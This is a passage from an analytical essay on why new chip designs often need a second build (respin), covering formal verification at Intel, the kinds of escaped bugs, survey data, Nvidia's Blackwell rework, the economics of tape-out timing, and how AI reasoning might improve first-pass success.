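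With the Core i7, Intel went further and made proof the main check on the execution cluster, the section of each core that does the calculations. The cluster carries out more than 2,700 different microinstructions, the small steps into which a processor breaks its instructions. The team used simulation for early checks and some stress tests, but dropped the large random-testing campaign that would normally have followed.

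To keep the proofs manageable, the team proved each microinstruction separately, and direct symbolic simulation was enough for most of them. For addition of floating-point numbers, which have a fractional part and a scale, the team divided the inputs into cases and proved each one. For multiplication, it cut the circuit into stages, proved what each stage did, and then showed that the stages together gave the right product. The team also separated the execution cluster from the rest of the chip by making assumptions about the signals the cluster would receive. A false assumption could have hidden a bug, so software turned each assumption into a check that ran during simulations of the whole chip. These checks exposed many assumptions that the team had to correct.

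Other teams have split processor proofs in similar ways. *Microcode Verification*, a paper on proving that the programs inside a processor are correct, builds theorems about subroutines by combining proofs about shorter sequences and loops.

The Core i7 work took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people working at a time. A team testing the cluster in the usual way would have been about the same size or slightly smaller. The routine proof runs used a fraction of the computing that a normal set of simulations would have needed. Three bugs in the cluster still reached the first chips and needed fixing before production, but every other cluster had more.

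One of these bugs escaped because the written specification for an operation left out a condition, and another because the team had not finished the relevant proof by tape-out. In the third case, the cluster correctly followed an agreed procedure for communicating with the memory section, but the procedure gave the wrong result. Simulation of the whole chip had caught two more bugs that the proofs had missed, one because of an outdated specification and the other because of unfinished work. The team had not proved anything false in any of the five cases.

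This is good evidence that proof can replace most testing for a suitable part of a chip, but the execution cluster was unusually suitable. Its calculations mostly flow in one direction, which suits symbolic simulation, and the processor's manuals specify most of the correct results in detail. Intel also had years of earlier proofs to reuse. The comparison with other clusters was also uncontrolled, since the calculation logic might have had fewer escapes than memory or scheduling under any method.

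### What would cheap proofs change?

The Core i7 team used less computing than testers would have, but it needed people with a rare combination of skills. An AI that made expert reasoning cheap would make that trade-off more attractive. Proof also suits an AI that makes mistakes, because software can check each step of a finished proof. If an AI proposes a hundred invariants and 99 are wrong, the checker rejects those 99 and the firm loses only some computing time. It is much harder to catch the mistake when an AI wrongly judges that code looks correct.

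The rest of Intel's processor was probably much harder to prove, and Intel could not easily have found enough people who knew how. High wages alone do not explain why it had not been proved. Kaivola and colleagues divide a core into four clusters plus the microcode. At 20 person-years each, proving all five would have taken about 100 person-years, a small part of a project that used at least 1,000. An AI might help with both the difficulty and the shortage of experts, but it would have to find ways of splitting up designs that human experts had not found, as well as write the familiar kinds of proof more cheaply.

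Cheap proofs may also save little until they cover whole components, and then save a great deal. Kaivola and colleagues argue that proving some aspects of a component hardly reduces the testing it needs. Random tests catch unexpected bugs because they exercise the whole component, so engineers still have to cover the proved aspects to reach the unproved ones. On this view, a firm that proves half of a component pays for half the proofs and nearly all the tests. It can drop most of the testing, as Intel did, only when the proofs cover the whole component.

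Teams could use formal proof on many more chip designs. According to SemiWiki, they used formal tools to check stated properties in 35% of designs in 2022. AI has begun to help with the preparation. Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2025 that early customers of Synopsys were using its AI assistant to generate assertions, which are statements of required behaviour that engineers can test in simulation or try to prove. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants report using AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% call it broadly integrated. These figures cover verification as a whole, so they don't show how many teams use AI to write proofs or how well it works.

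A designer who expected to prove everything might also design differently. Kaivola and colleagues say that Intel's engineers optimise their code so heavily around expected conditions that it is often "almost wrong", which makes it hard to prove correct. An AI could choose a plainer design and accept a somewhat slower chip. It could also pair a complicated processor with a small, simple one that rechecks each result before the chip uses it. If the small processor catches and corrects every error, only the small one needs a complete proof of its calculations. The extra circuitry uses space and power, but that matters less to someone who mainly wants a working chip soon.

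Even if proofs become easy to produce, someone still has to specify what the chip should do. Three of the five bugs that the Core i7 proofs missed came from faulty specifications. Some of this work is routine, and an AI could do it. Kaivola and colleagues think that automatically comparing their specifications with the separate model used for simulation would probably have caught at least two of the three. Behaviour that nobody knows how to specify is a harder problem. Siemens' Harry Foster told Semiconductor Engineering that the complex workloads of accelerators cause unpredictable behaviour that engineers "don't even know how to describe semantically". Easier proofs may therefore help least with AI accelerators, which matter most to the chip technology feedback loop.

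## What gets past the checks, and would a more capable designer have caught it?

A more capable designer could plausibly catch 40% to 80% of the errors that escape verification and force a respin. That range is a rough judgement, because industry surveys record which part of a chip was at fault, such as the logic or analog circuits, but not what would have revealed the fault before the chip was built. Even at 80%, many projects would still need a respin.

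### Four kinds of escape

We can sort escapes, the errors that get past the checks, by what would have prevented them. An oversight is an error that anyone could have seen in the existing design by looking in the right place. A rare-trigger error needs such an unlikely combination of events that only far more simulated cycles, or a proof, would expose it. In a specification error, the chip matches its specification, but the specification is wrong, omits the case, or conflicts with the software. A model error comes from a physical effect that the simulation left out or got wrong.

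*Performance Verification of the AmpereOne CPU Core* (2026) describes a clear oversight in the chip company Ampere's first processor cores. A core keeps a table of where past jumps in a program led so that it can predict the next instruction. Ampere's logic did not consistently fill in the top bits of the addresses involved. Ordinary programs usually run at low addresses, where those bits are zeros. The operating system often runs at addresses that begin with a row of ones, and there the core kept predicting wrongly. A wrong prediction slows the core but does not change the result, so a test that compared only results would have passed. A careful reader could have found the error in the code, or noticed that the tests hardly covered high addresses. The paper attributes most of the performance bugs that got past Ampere's checks to similar gaps in its tests.

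Greater intelligence should remove most oversights, since by definition the design already contains everything needed to find them. Current AI systems are not yet capable enough. *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (2026) tested two AI agents on 511 real problems from hardware projects, and they failed to resolve 61% and 66% of them. Most of their failures on design code involved control flow, the logic that decides what a circuit does next, and they did even worse on faulty testbenches. These were agents from early 2026, so the result is better evidence of how hard such bugs are than of what a much better system could do.

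Errors triggered only by rare conditions are common in finished processors. *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on faster processor testing, counts more than 2,600 published errata (manufacturers' notices of known flaws) across Intel's and AMD's processor families. In one, an AMD Zen 3 processor may fail to alert a debugging tool set to watch for a write to memory. This happens only when the write crosses the boundary between two 4-kilobyte blocks and under rare internal timing. A better designer can work out which combinations of conditions look dangerous and aim tests or proofs at them, though this still takes some computing time.

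Specification errors are harder to judge. Of the three calculation-section bugs that reached the first Core i7 chips, two were specification errors. A more capable designer could compare documents, look for cases they don't cover and ask the people responsible. It could also write the missing software early and run it against the design. None of this helps when a customer wants something new after tape-out, because the specification was correct when the team followed it.

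The available information limits how well a designer can catch model errors, because even one who understands the physics perfectly may lack the numbers to put into the equations. If someone has already measured the relevant materials and devices, a more capable designer can combine those measurements in ways that the standard tools do not. If nobody has, the designer can leave a wider margin or make a test piece.

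Real failures don't always fit one kind. *nBMS, a Neuromorphic Battery Management System with a Silicon-Validated Spiking State-of-Charge Core* (2026) describes a circuit that estimates how much charge an aircraft battery has left. The design passed three levels of simulation with every bit correct, including one that modelled the timing of the finished layout, but it failed when loaded onto an FPGA. The designers made three versions, and each failed in a different way, at a point where the arithmetic for certain artificial neurons reached values about a hundred times larger than correct addition could give. They suspected a piece of code that the synthesis software handled unreliably. If experienced engineers know to avoid such code, this was an oversight. It was also a kind of model error, because the simulations misrepresented the circuit the software had made, though no unknown physics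 was involved.

### Where the reported causes fit

The Siemens survey asks participants which flaws contributed to a respin, and they can name several. Logic and functional flaws have been the most commonly reported in round after round. The table lists the main reported causes and the kinds of escape each could include.

| Reported cause | Reported weight | Kinds of escape it could include |
|---|---|---|
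| Logic or functional flaws | About 50% of failures in 2022 | Oversights, rare-trigger errors and specification errors |
| Analog tuning | 41% in 2020 | Model errors, but also oversights |
| Power consumption | Third in 2022 | Model errors, or software that works the chip harder than expected |
| Clocking | Fourth in 2022 | Mostly oversights and rare-trigger errors |
| Yield | Fifth in 2022 | Mostly model errors |
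| Safety features | 11% in 2020 | Oversights and specification errors |
| Security features | 10% in 2020 | Oversights and specification errors |
| Firmware | Named in 2026 | Oversights and specification errors |

The 2022 entries, including the ranking of respin causes, come from SemiWiki. The 2020 percentages come from Siemens, and the 2026 entry comes from Siemens' latest results. The last column is an interpretation, since the survey does not sort flaws this way.

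Because the causes overlap, fixing one prevents a smaller share of respins than the share it contributes to. Suppose that logic flaws contribute to 50% of respins and analog flaws to 41%, independently of each other. About 20% of respins then involve both. A designer who removed every logic flaw but no analog flaws would prevent at most about 30% of respins, because analog flaws would still force the 20% that involve both.

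#### Logic flaws and specifications

Siemens also asks what caused the logic flaws. It reports that in the 2022 round, design errors were the most common cause and were becoming more common, while changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications were a recurring complaint. The ranking depends on how the answers are grouped. De Luna (2018), in *What ARE the Root Causes of Functional Flaws?*, adds together the two specification categories from the 2018 round and finds that they exceed design errors. He was marketing director of a company that sells specification software, but adding the categories is reasonable if participants who named both are counted only once.

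In Semiconductor Engineering's 2025 article on the survey, a Synopsys executive says that 70% of respins are "design errors due to changes in the spec", and explains that somebody misunderstood the specification. A better reader would have avoided misreading a clear specification, but a customer may change the specification in a way no designer could have predicted. The 70% figure seems to include both misreadings and changes, so it doesn't show how many of these respins better reasoning would have prevented.

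The same article gives a more direct reason to think oversights are common. Ashish Darbari, who runs the formal verification company Axiomise, says that in project after project his firm finds mistakes in how the design handles error cases within the first two or three weeks. He attributes these mistakes to designers running out of time. Darbari has a commercial interest in saying this, but if outside experts can find such mistakes that quickly, more time and attention before tape-out would remove them.

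#### Are analog flaws failures of physics?

Analog circuits handle continuously varying voltages rather than ones and zeros, and they connect a chip to radios, sensors and other chips. Tuning means getting such a circuit close enough to its intended performance. Dempsey (2020) reports in *Analog surges as cause of IC respins* that the 41% share was almost twice the 2018 share. The increase could be due to an unusual sample, but Siemens found the problem again in 2022, when analog issues had caused respins in nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million gates.

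Flaws can get past the checks because the models used in simulation are inaccurate. Semiconductor Engineering's article on the analog problem gives examples. On the newest manufacturing processes, the small differences between supposedly identical transistors are very hard to model, and so are the unwanted electrical effects of nearby wires. In a memory interface, a timing error of a fraction of a picosecond can make reads and writes unreliable. Companies make test chips to compare simulations with real parts and correct the simulations.

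But only about 16% of the analog cases in 2020 were on 7-nanometre or newer processes, and designs on processes as old as 150 nanometres had the same trouble. Factories have had many years to measure transistors on the old processes, so missing physical data probably explains only a minority of the failures. The article suggests that designs on old processes also fail because teams now have to combine analog and digital circuits that they used to design separately. These circuits increasingly control each other, and a commenter attributes most of the problems to analog and digital engineers failing to understand one another. A designer expert in both might avoid many of these failures without new measurements.

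Some analog failures also resemble rare-trigger errors. Chips for cars may have to meet a standard of five or six sigma, meaning a circuit must still work when its transistors vary by five or six standard deviations from the average. At six sigma, random variation in one direction exceeds the limit about once in a billion cases, so finding one such case by simulating randomly chosen transistors would take about a billion runs. A better method can concentrate on the extreme cases, but it needs accurate statistics from the factory, which has the fewest measurements of those cases.

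The causes of first-pass failure have shifted somewhat away from pure logic. In the 2018 survey, Siemens found that logic and clocking flaws had become less common since 2012. It attributed the lower first-pass rate to signals arriving too early or too late, drops in supply voltage, and circuits that mix analog and digital. Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that in 2024 the share of logic flaws was stable or falling, while yield, reliability, safety and security problems were rising. An AI that only wrote better RTL would not address a growing part of the problem.

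FPGA projects offer a useful comparison because their engineers buy chips whose transistors someone else has already designed and tested. SemiWiki lists the kinds of bug that escaped into finished FPGA products, with logic flaws at 53%, firmware at 31%, clocking at 29% and signal paths that were too slow at 28%. Much still goes wrong even when the designers need to know little about transistors, which supports the view that most escapes are mistakes. The support is only modest, because an FPGA team can fix an error by reloading the design and so has less reason to look for every one.

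### When every block passes

Some products fail because of interactions even though every block passed its checks. It is harder to tell whether a more capable designer would have caught these failures. Verification Academy notes that the interactions often cross the boundaries between hardware, firmware, workloads and power control, which different teams may own and check separately. The 2026 survey round doesn't show how often products fail this way.

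Suppose a power controller lowers the voltage of an idle memory to save energy, and a network block then wakes the memory to store a packet. Both blocks follow their specifications, but neither specification covers how long the network block must wait for the voltage to recover, so the block sometimes writes too soon and loses data. The recovery time is a physical quantity, and the failure may be too rare for the tests to catch. A person who understood both blocks might have spotted the problem quickly.

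Ampere found a bug of this type. When a core switched between its secure and non-secure states, the logic did not turn one of the core's performance features back on. Two verification teams had each covered part of the situation, but neither had covered the switch. An AI that could read the whole design and every test plan would not need to divide the work that way, which might be its largest advantage over human teams.

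Even a designer that reads everything may not consider every interaction. A chip with 100 blocks has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and each group can interact in many ways, so the designer has to judge which interactions matter. Human engineers develop that judgement partly from the failures they have seen, and an AI might acquire much of it from old bug reports. Those reports would help less with a new kind of accelerator meant to run software that nobody has written yet.

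### The arithmetic of a rare error

Suppose that a bug has one chance in 10^14 of occurring in any clock cycle, and that the team simulates 10^13 cycles before tape-out. The chance of missing it is

(1 − 10^−14)^(10^13) ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

So the team misses the bug about 90% of the time. A finished chip running at 1.5 GHz triggers it after about 18.5 hours on average, and a thousand chips running together trigger it in about a minute. The first day in the laboratory can therefore reveal a bug that months of simulation missed, even if the team was careful.

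Running more cycles improves the chance of finding the bug, but slowly. A 95% chance takes about 3 × 10^14 cycles, which would take nine and a half years on one emulator running a million cycles a second, or about five weeks on a hundred emulators. The Siemens and NVIDIA run of some 3 × 10^13 cycles would still miss the bug about 74% of the time.

This calculation assumes random stimulus, so that each simulated cycle has the same small, independent chance of triggering the bug as a cycle in real use. Engineers don't test that way, and they do much better as a result. Suppose the bug requires a full queue and an interrupt at the same time, and each occurs independently in one cycle out of 10^7. Together they occur once in 10^14 cycles. A test that keeps the queue full raises the chance to one in 10^7, and an emulator then triggers the bug in about ten seconds. If the test also sends an interrupt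 every hundred cycles, even a slow simulation will find the bug within about a minute. A proof covers the combination without waiting for it to occur.

The gain comes entirely from knowing, or guessing, that queues and interrupts might interact badly. A better designer could therefore replace enormous amounts of simulation with thought. *Logic Bug Detection and Localization Using Symbolic Quick Error Detection* describes a bug as an activation condition paired with an effect. A tester has to get both right, because a simulation that triggers the bug will still miss it if no check detects the effect.

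The assumption can also be too optimistic. If no test runs code at high addresses, a bug like Ampere's will never appear in simulation, however many cycles the team runs, but a chip running an operating system would hit it almost at once. A bug may also appear only after a long uninterrupted run. A 40-bit counter that adds one each cycle takes about 12 minutes to overflow on a 1.5 GHz chip, but a million short simulations that each start from zero will never overflow it. An engineer who thinks of the problem can start the counter near its limit.

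*AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) describes how a team using a language model to help design hardware for quantum-resistant encryption, and the model itself, read too much into a clean test. After about 84,000 checks without an error, the team claimed zero failures. Even if those checks had been a random sample of real use, they would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the hardware failed less than once in about 28,000 checks. Later tests exposed a bug, which the team misdiagnosed twice before proving that the same conditions always produced it. Errors that look random often have a definite cause like this, which a good enough reasoner could in principle work out from the design.

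### Nvidia's change to Blackwell

In 2024 Nvidia had to change its most important product, the AI processor Blackwell, shortly before mass production. Blackwell, announced that March, is built from two large pieces of silicon that work as one. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC makes the silicon and assembles the package. According to Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, Blackwell was the first high-volume product to use CoWoS-L, a new TSMC packaging method. The older method mounts everything on one large slab of silicon, which becomes more fragile at larger sizes. CoWoS-L instead uses an organic layer containing small silicon bridges that carry signals between the chips.

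Nvidia has said little about what failed. The Next Platform (2024) reports that its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in August that the company had changed the Blackwell mask "to improve production yield". On the same earnings call, according to Quartz, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had not needed any functional changes. In October, according to TechCentral, he said that the chip worked but a design flaw had made the yield low, and that the flaw was "100% Nvidia's fault".

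Patel and colleagues give a fuller account. Silicon and organic material expand by different amounts when they get hot, which can warp a package that combines them. TSMC also has to place the bridges very precisely. They also report rumours that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges, the top few metal layers of the main chip, and the solder bumps that connect that chip to the package. A change to the top metal layers would fit Huang's remark, since it could leave the chip's transistors and logic unchanged.

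TSMC found the Blackwell flaw late in the preparations for mass production, according to Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang*. By then Nvidia had shipped samples to customers. A forum post, *Why the Blackwell delay?*, reproduces a news report that Nvidia would need a new test run at TSMC before mass production could begin. On these accounts, design work missed a flaw that emerged in physical production.

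The fix probably caused a delay of about three months. CRN's *Nvidia*, a report on the August earnings call, mentions earlier press reports of a delay of three months or more. Nvidia did not confirm that figure but said production would ramp up in its fourth quarter (November 2024 to January 2025). Fortune (2024) noted that this was still within the period Nvidia had announced, though at the late end. Patel and colleagues thought the problem would reduce volumes more than it delayed the first shipments. They also blamed a shortage of CoWoS-L capacity, so the flaw can't account for every late delivery.

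If the reported cause is right, this was a model error, though the physics was known. Engineers have understood thermal expansion for centuries, and they can simulate how a package will bend if they know its materials and the temperatures it will face. But they lacked experience making this package in large numbers. A more capable designer might have calculated that the margins were thin, or asked for more trial packages before settling the design. It might not have been able to predict the yield, because that depends on how consistently the factory places and bonds the parts.

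Huang's acceptance of blame suggests that Nvidia could have avoided the flaw, which would make it closer to an oversight. But he was also denying reports of tension with a supplier that Nvidia depends on, so he had good reason to be generous. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia also planned a version with a single main chip, which could use the older packaging method. A designer who wanted above all to avoid a second build might have started with that more cautious design and accepted a less powerful product.

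### How much could reasoning remove?

Human engineers have already become much better at catching errors before the hardware is built. *EDA In IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000) reports that simulation found 84% of the logic design problems in IBM's 3081 computer, from the early 1980s, before the hardware existed. By 2000 the standard was above 96%, so the share of problems that escaped had fallen at least fourfold, from 16% to under 4%.

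At that rate, a large design still has many errors left. If the 7,855 bugs that Intel found in the Pentium 4 before tape-out had been 96% of the total, more than 300 would have remained in the physical chip. Leaving only one would have meant finding about 99.99%. Most of these bugs would not force a respin, and a better designer would make fewer to begin with. But the comparison explains how verification can improve for decades while first-pass success stays near 30%.

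As a rough estimate, suppose half of the errors that force respins are in logic and specifications, and the other half are physical errors in analog circuits, timing, power and yield. On cautious assumptions, better reasoning would catch 60% of the logic and specification errors and 20% of the physical ones, or 40% overall. That would be about right if many specifications change late and most analog failures depend on missing measurements. On generous assumptions, better reasoning would catch 90% of the logic and specification errors and 70% of the physical ones, or 80% overall. The generous case relies on evidence that analog failures are common even on old, well-measured processes. Both cases assume the designer can use any amount of simulation and existing data, but can't run new physical trials.

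Under the simple model of independent errors, removing 40% of the serious errors raises the 2026 first-pass rate from 5% to about 17%, and removing 80% raises it to about 55%. Starting from the 2020 rate of 32%, the same improvements give about 50% and 80%. The uncertainty about today's rate therefore matters almost as much as the uncertainty about how many serious errors reasoning can remove.

The time saved might not be proportional to the number of escapes removed. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) calculates a chip's expected delivery time as the time to the first build plus, for each possible kind of respin, its probability multiplied by the delay it adds. A metal-only respin adds less delay than a full one, and some errors need no respin. *E-QED* (2017), a paper on tracing electrical faults in finished chips, lists changes to the clock speed or voltage among the possible fixes. If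 an AI removed mostly errors that were quick to fix, it would save little time. *E-QED* also says that the most difficult bugs increasingly escape, so the errors left over might also take longest to find.

Chip companies could narrow the estimate considerably from their own records. Ampere's engineers reviewed each performance escape to work out why their tests had missed it, and a similar review of respins at several large firms would show how many of the errors were already visible in the design. The surveys can't show this, and few firms have much reason to publish the mistakes that led to their respins.

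## Are second builds a technical limit or a commercial choice?

Second builds are probably caused by both technical limits and commercial choices. A firm can often avoid a second build by checking the design for longer before tape-out, but the delay may cost more than the second build would. In that case the second build is a commercial choice, and faster checking could change it. Other firms need second builds because they don't know how to avoid them. When verification improved in the past, the industry mostly used the gain to build more complicated chips rather than to reduce second builds.

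### When to stop checking

Simulation finds many errors early on and fewer as the easy ones run out. *Managing Experimentation in the Design of New Products* (Thomke, 1998) argues that designers should switch to prototypes when simulation becomes the less efficient way to find the next error. For a chip, this means another month of checking is justified only if it saves more in expected respin costs than the delay costs.

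Here is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose each month of delay costs a firm $50 million, and a respin takes five months and needs $30 million of new masks. A respin then costs

5 × $50 million + $30 million = $280 million

Another month of checking costs $50 million, so it is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a $280 million respin by more than 50/280, or about 18 percentage points. If a month would lower the chance from 60% to 50%, it would save $28 million on average, so the firm should tape out now, even though it will probably have to build again.

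More generally, if a month's delay costs c, a respin takes L months and the masks cost M, the threshold is c/(Lc + M). The table applies this to three imaginary firms.

| Imaginary firm | Cost of a month's delay | Length of a respin | Masks | Cut in respin risk that justifies another month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large chipmaker | $50M | 5 months | $30M | 18 points |
| The same firm with a faster factory | $50M | 2 months | $30M | 38 points |
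| Start-up with few sales to lose | $2M | 5 months | $30M | 5 points |

If AI did the same checking in a tenth of the time, the large chipmaker would pay $5 million for it instead of $50 million. Its threshold would fall to about 1.8 points, so it should check much more thoroughly before building. A faster factory has the opposite effect, because it makes a failed build less costly.

How far first-pass success would rise depends on how quickly checking removes the remaining errors. In the earlier model of independent errors, suppose the large chipmaker's design has an average of three serious errors, which gives it a 5% chance of working first time. Suppose also that each month of checking at human speed removes a third of the serious errors that remain. Successive months would raise the chance to 14%, 26%, 41%, 55% and 67%. No single month would add 18 points, so the firm tapes out with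 a 5% chance. If checking were ten times as fast, the firm would do ten months' worth in one month and tape out with a 95% chance.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each month of checking removed half of the remaining errors, the firm would check for three months even at human speed and reach a first-pass success rate of 69%. If the design also had an average of 0.5 errors that only a physical chip could reveal, tenfold faster checking would raise the rate to only about 56%. Faster thinking alone may not make checking ten times faster, but even the roughly fivefold gain estimated earlier would bring the firm in the first version of the example to about 89%. A low first-pass rate can therefore occur even when designers could have found many of the errors but had no commercial reason to look for them.

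Thomke's study gives some evidence that engineers respond to the price of a build. He compared similar projects that used either application-specific chips or programmable ones, which need no factory run. The teams with programmable chips made many more prototypes and needed less than half as many person-months. Thomke attributed over 43% of the difference to how the teams experimented. But he also found that firms don't always stop simulating at the best time. According to INFORMS's *GET IT WRONG THE FIRST TIME, SAYS HARVARD PROFESSOR* (1998), some chip designers stopped too early because the time scheduled for simulation had run out, and rivalry between the simulation and prototype teams also interfered.

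### Using the first chip to find the bugs

Engineers learn a great deal from a failed first build, which the worked example treats as a pure loss. Tech Design Forum's *Early tape-out* reports that at a 2014 conference panel, Sharad Kumar of the chipmaker Freescale proposed taping out early on purpose. Several of Freescale's recent networking chips had needed respins, and he wanted to avoid three revisions on the next manufacturing process. He argued that an early chip could run far more tests than a simulator, and that customers who received samples often found problems that Freescale had missed. He thought spending longer testing the first chip would give the firm a better chance of meeting its production date.

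A firm that follows this plan will never report first-silicon success, but its extra build adds less time than the formula D + nB implies. Engineers can keep checking the design while the factory makes the early chip, so part of B overlaps with D.

Kevin Reick of IBM told the same panel that the plan could backfire. A bad enough bug in the first chip can stop all further testing, and a respin of IBM's Power 8 processor took about three months. Engineers can sometimes switch off the faulty part, but then they can't test whatever depends on it. On one chip, IBM had to disable the data cache, a small, fast memory that the processor uses constantly, and later found more bugs that this had hidden. The panel was split about evenly, according to Design & Reuse's *The Risks & Rewards of Early Tapeout* (2014). Reick also pointed out that factories offer only narrow slots for starting a chip, so some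 teams tape out when their slot comes up, even if weighing the risks would favor a different date.

### How much do the masks matter?

Masks have become much more expensive. In 2022, SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* put the cost of a full set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for 90- to 45-nanometre processes, more than $1 million at 28 nanometres, more than $10 million at 7 and close to $40 million at 3. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) cites an estimate of more than $30 million for N2, a 2-nanometre process, and puts the cost of a whole chip project at over $400 million.

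For a firm with large sales, the delay still costs more than the masks. The 2014 panellists estimated $5 million to $6 million for a mask set on the newest processes of the time. Eric Rentschler of Mentor Graphics compared this with a product bringing in $3 million to $6 million a day and concluded that "the mask cost is nothing". His comparison overstates the loss, because some customers will wait and buy later, but losing even a tenth of that revenue would exceed the price of the masks within three weeks. A start-up may be unable to raise the money for a second mask set, so it has a strong reason to get the first build right.

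### Two first builds that went into production

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running neural networks, went into its data centres in 2015. In 2013, Google had projected that it would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day, so it wanted a chip quickly. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team designed, verified, built and deployed the TPU in 15 months. Norman Jouppi, who worked on the chip, said in The Next Platform's *First In-Depth Look at Google's TPU Architecture* that Google shipped the first silicon "with no bug fixes or mask changes". The chip was in production use 22 days after the first tests, according to The Register (2016).

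The TPU's design was unusually easy to check. Its core is a 256-by-256 grid of identical units that multiply and add. Control logic, which Jouppi and colleagues say is much larger and harder to design in an ordinary processor, takes up 2% of the chip. A server sends the TPU its instructions, and there are only about a dozen kinds. The team left out hardware for exploiting zeros in the data because it would have taken too long. The chip also used a 28-nanometre process and ran at 700 MHz, whereas the Intel processors in the same servers used a 22-nanometre process and ran at 2.3 GHz.

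Nvidia couldn't afford a second attempt at the RIVA 128, its 1997 graphics chip. Jensen Huang told the podcast Acquired that the usual method was to build a chip, write the software, fix the bugs and build again, and that Nvidia would have gone out of business before it finished. With about six months of money left, the company bought an emulator from a firm that was shutting down for lack of customers. Its engineers ran all their software on the emulated chip, including the games they had, and waited perhaps an hour for each frame. They then taped out and went straight to production.

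When Nvidia's first chip, the NV1, came back from the factory, 90% of it didn't work, Huang recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia Co-founders Remember Their Startup Roller Coaster Ride*. The contrast with the RIVA 128 suggests that thorough emulation helped, although by 1997 the engineers also had more experience. Even so, the RIVA 128 supported only 8 of the 32 ways of blending colours in Microsoft's graphics standard. Huang says he learned this too late to change it, and Nvidia had to persuade game developers to use those eight.

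Both projects had a strong reason to hurry and were willing to use a chip that did less than its designers would have liked. Small size and a tight budget don't explain both successes, since Huang describes the RIVA 128 as the biggest chip anyone had imagined building at the time, and Google could easily have paid for another build. Many ordinary projects could also accept a less capable chip to save time, so these cases support the view that firms choose some of their respins. They are weak evidence of how many, because about 30% of surveyed projects succeeded at the first build in the 2010s, which makes it easy to find successes and think of reasons for them afterwards.

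### What Intel's managers now demand

Large chipmakers differ greatly in how many builds they need. SemiAnalysis counted six revisions before Intel could ship its Ice Lake server processor. By mid-2022 the next one, Sapphire Rapids, had been through 12 steppings in two years and still wasn't ready. Nvidia often took less than a year from first chip to product. SemiAnalysis blames Intel's checking methods. One reader objected that Sapphire Rapids combines many more kinds of specialised circuit than an Nvidia processor does. That is a fair objection, but complexity alone seems unlikely to account for a dozen steppings.

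In May 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced that designs must go into production from the first build, A0. Tom's Hardware reports that he also approves each design himself before tape-out. Nenni (2026), in *Re-Spins Get You Fired, Says Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan*, quotes him on the penalty: "B0, you keep your job. Anything above that, you are fired." Engineers can therefore still keep their jobs after one respin. If Intel's respins were mostly a choice, they should now become rarer, perhaps because engineers check for longer or attempt less. Nenni mentions the concern that fear will discourage bold designs. It is too early to see the rule's effect.

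### Do more careful teams succeed more often?

Siemens compared safety-critical chip projects with others in its 2016 survey and concluded that a process meant to ensure safety doesn't necessarily ensure quality. It reached the same conclusion for FPGA projects in 2018 and 2020. These findings suggest that first-pass success doesn't depend mainly on how much a firm is willing to spend on checking. Makers of safety-critical chips have strong reasons to spend on it, because errors in a car, an aircraft or a medical device can kill people, and official standards require strict development processes.

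Comparing the number of builds is a poor test, because a car-chip maker can meet its safety duties by building and testing more prototypes. The FPGA result is harder to explain this way, because it counts serious bugs that reached the finished product. Siemens' explanation is that safety features are complicated and give engineers more to verify. Firms with safety duties may be checking more thoroughly, but on designs that are harder to verify.

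Skill seems to matter more. In the 2016 round, chip projects that used more of the established verification techniques were more likely to succeed at the first build. In 2018 and 2020, Siemens found a similar, statistically significant pattern among FPGA projects, where teams without serious escapes tended to use more of the techniques. Semiconductor Engineering, which published the 2020 results, called both this finding and the one about safety "somewhat surprising". The survey can't show that the techniques caused the success. Siemens points out that a team may say it measures coverage even when its list of situations to cover is poor.

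Experience may matter even more than technique. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Harry Foster says the recent decline in first-pass success is especially marked among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. These newcomers lack established chipmakers' knowledge of which unusual cases have caused past projects to fail, and many underestimate how much checking a chip needs. Some also bring habits from software, where a firm can release a product and patch it later. They end up with respins because they misjudge the risk, not because they decided a respin would be cheaper.

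Foster's article gives no separate success rate for newcomers, and he works for a company that sells them verification tools. Google is an obvious counterexample because it was still hiring the TPU team while designing the chip, although it hired veterans such as Jouppi. The explanation is still plausible. An AI that had learned from the established firms' failures could give newcomers the same judgement, but without those firms' records it might have to repeat some of the failures itself.

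### Would firms spend the gain on bigger chips?

The worked example assumes that the design stays the same, so faster checking leads to more first-pass successes. But past designs grew more complex. Verification Academy says that for most of the past 20 years, better tools and methods offset that growth and kept first-silicon success in a fairly stable range.

The gain may not last long if this continues. Semiconductor Engineering's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification* estimates that verification complexity grows roughly as the square of design complexity. On that rule, a tenfold improvement in verification allows a design only about 3.2 times as complex (the square root of 10) at the same risk. If design complexity doubled every two years, the industry would use up the improvement in a little over three years, and first-pass rates would return to their earlier level.

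The stable first-pass success rate gives some support to the commercial explanation. If firms add features until the risk of a respin is about as high as they will accept, the rate should stay roughly level. If errors were simply a technical limit, it would be a coincidence that better tools had offset growing complexity for so long. But the history doesn't fit well with a simple rule that firms stop checking when another month would cost more than the respin risk it removes. Rentschler said in 2014 that a respin took two or three months, up from a little over a month ten years earlier. Masks had also become more expensive. Both changes raised the cost of a respin relative to a month of checking, so firms should have checked more and succeeded more often. They didn't, probably because each month of checking removed less of the risk in a more complex design.

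An AI developer in a hurry wouldn't have to follow the industry's habit. It could keep the design simple, as Google did, and use faster checking to avoid a second build. Or it could accept the same risk as before and get a much more capable chip from each build. In that case, the first-pass rate would stay low, but hardware would still improve faster.

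## How long does one physical build take, and how far could that be cut?

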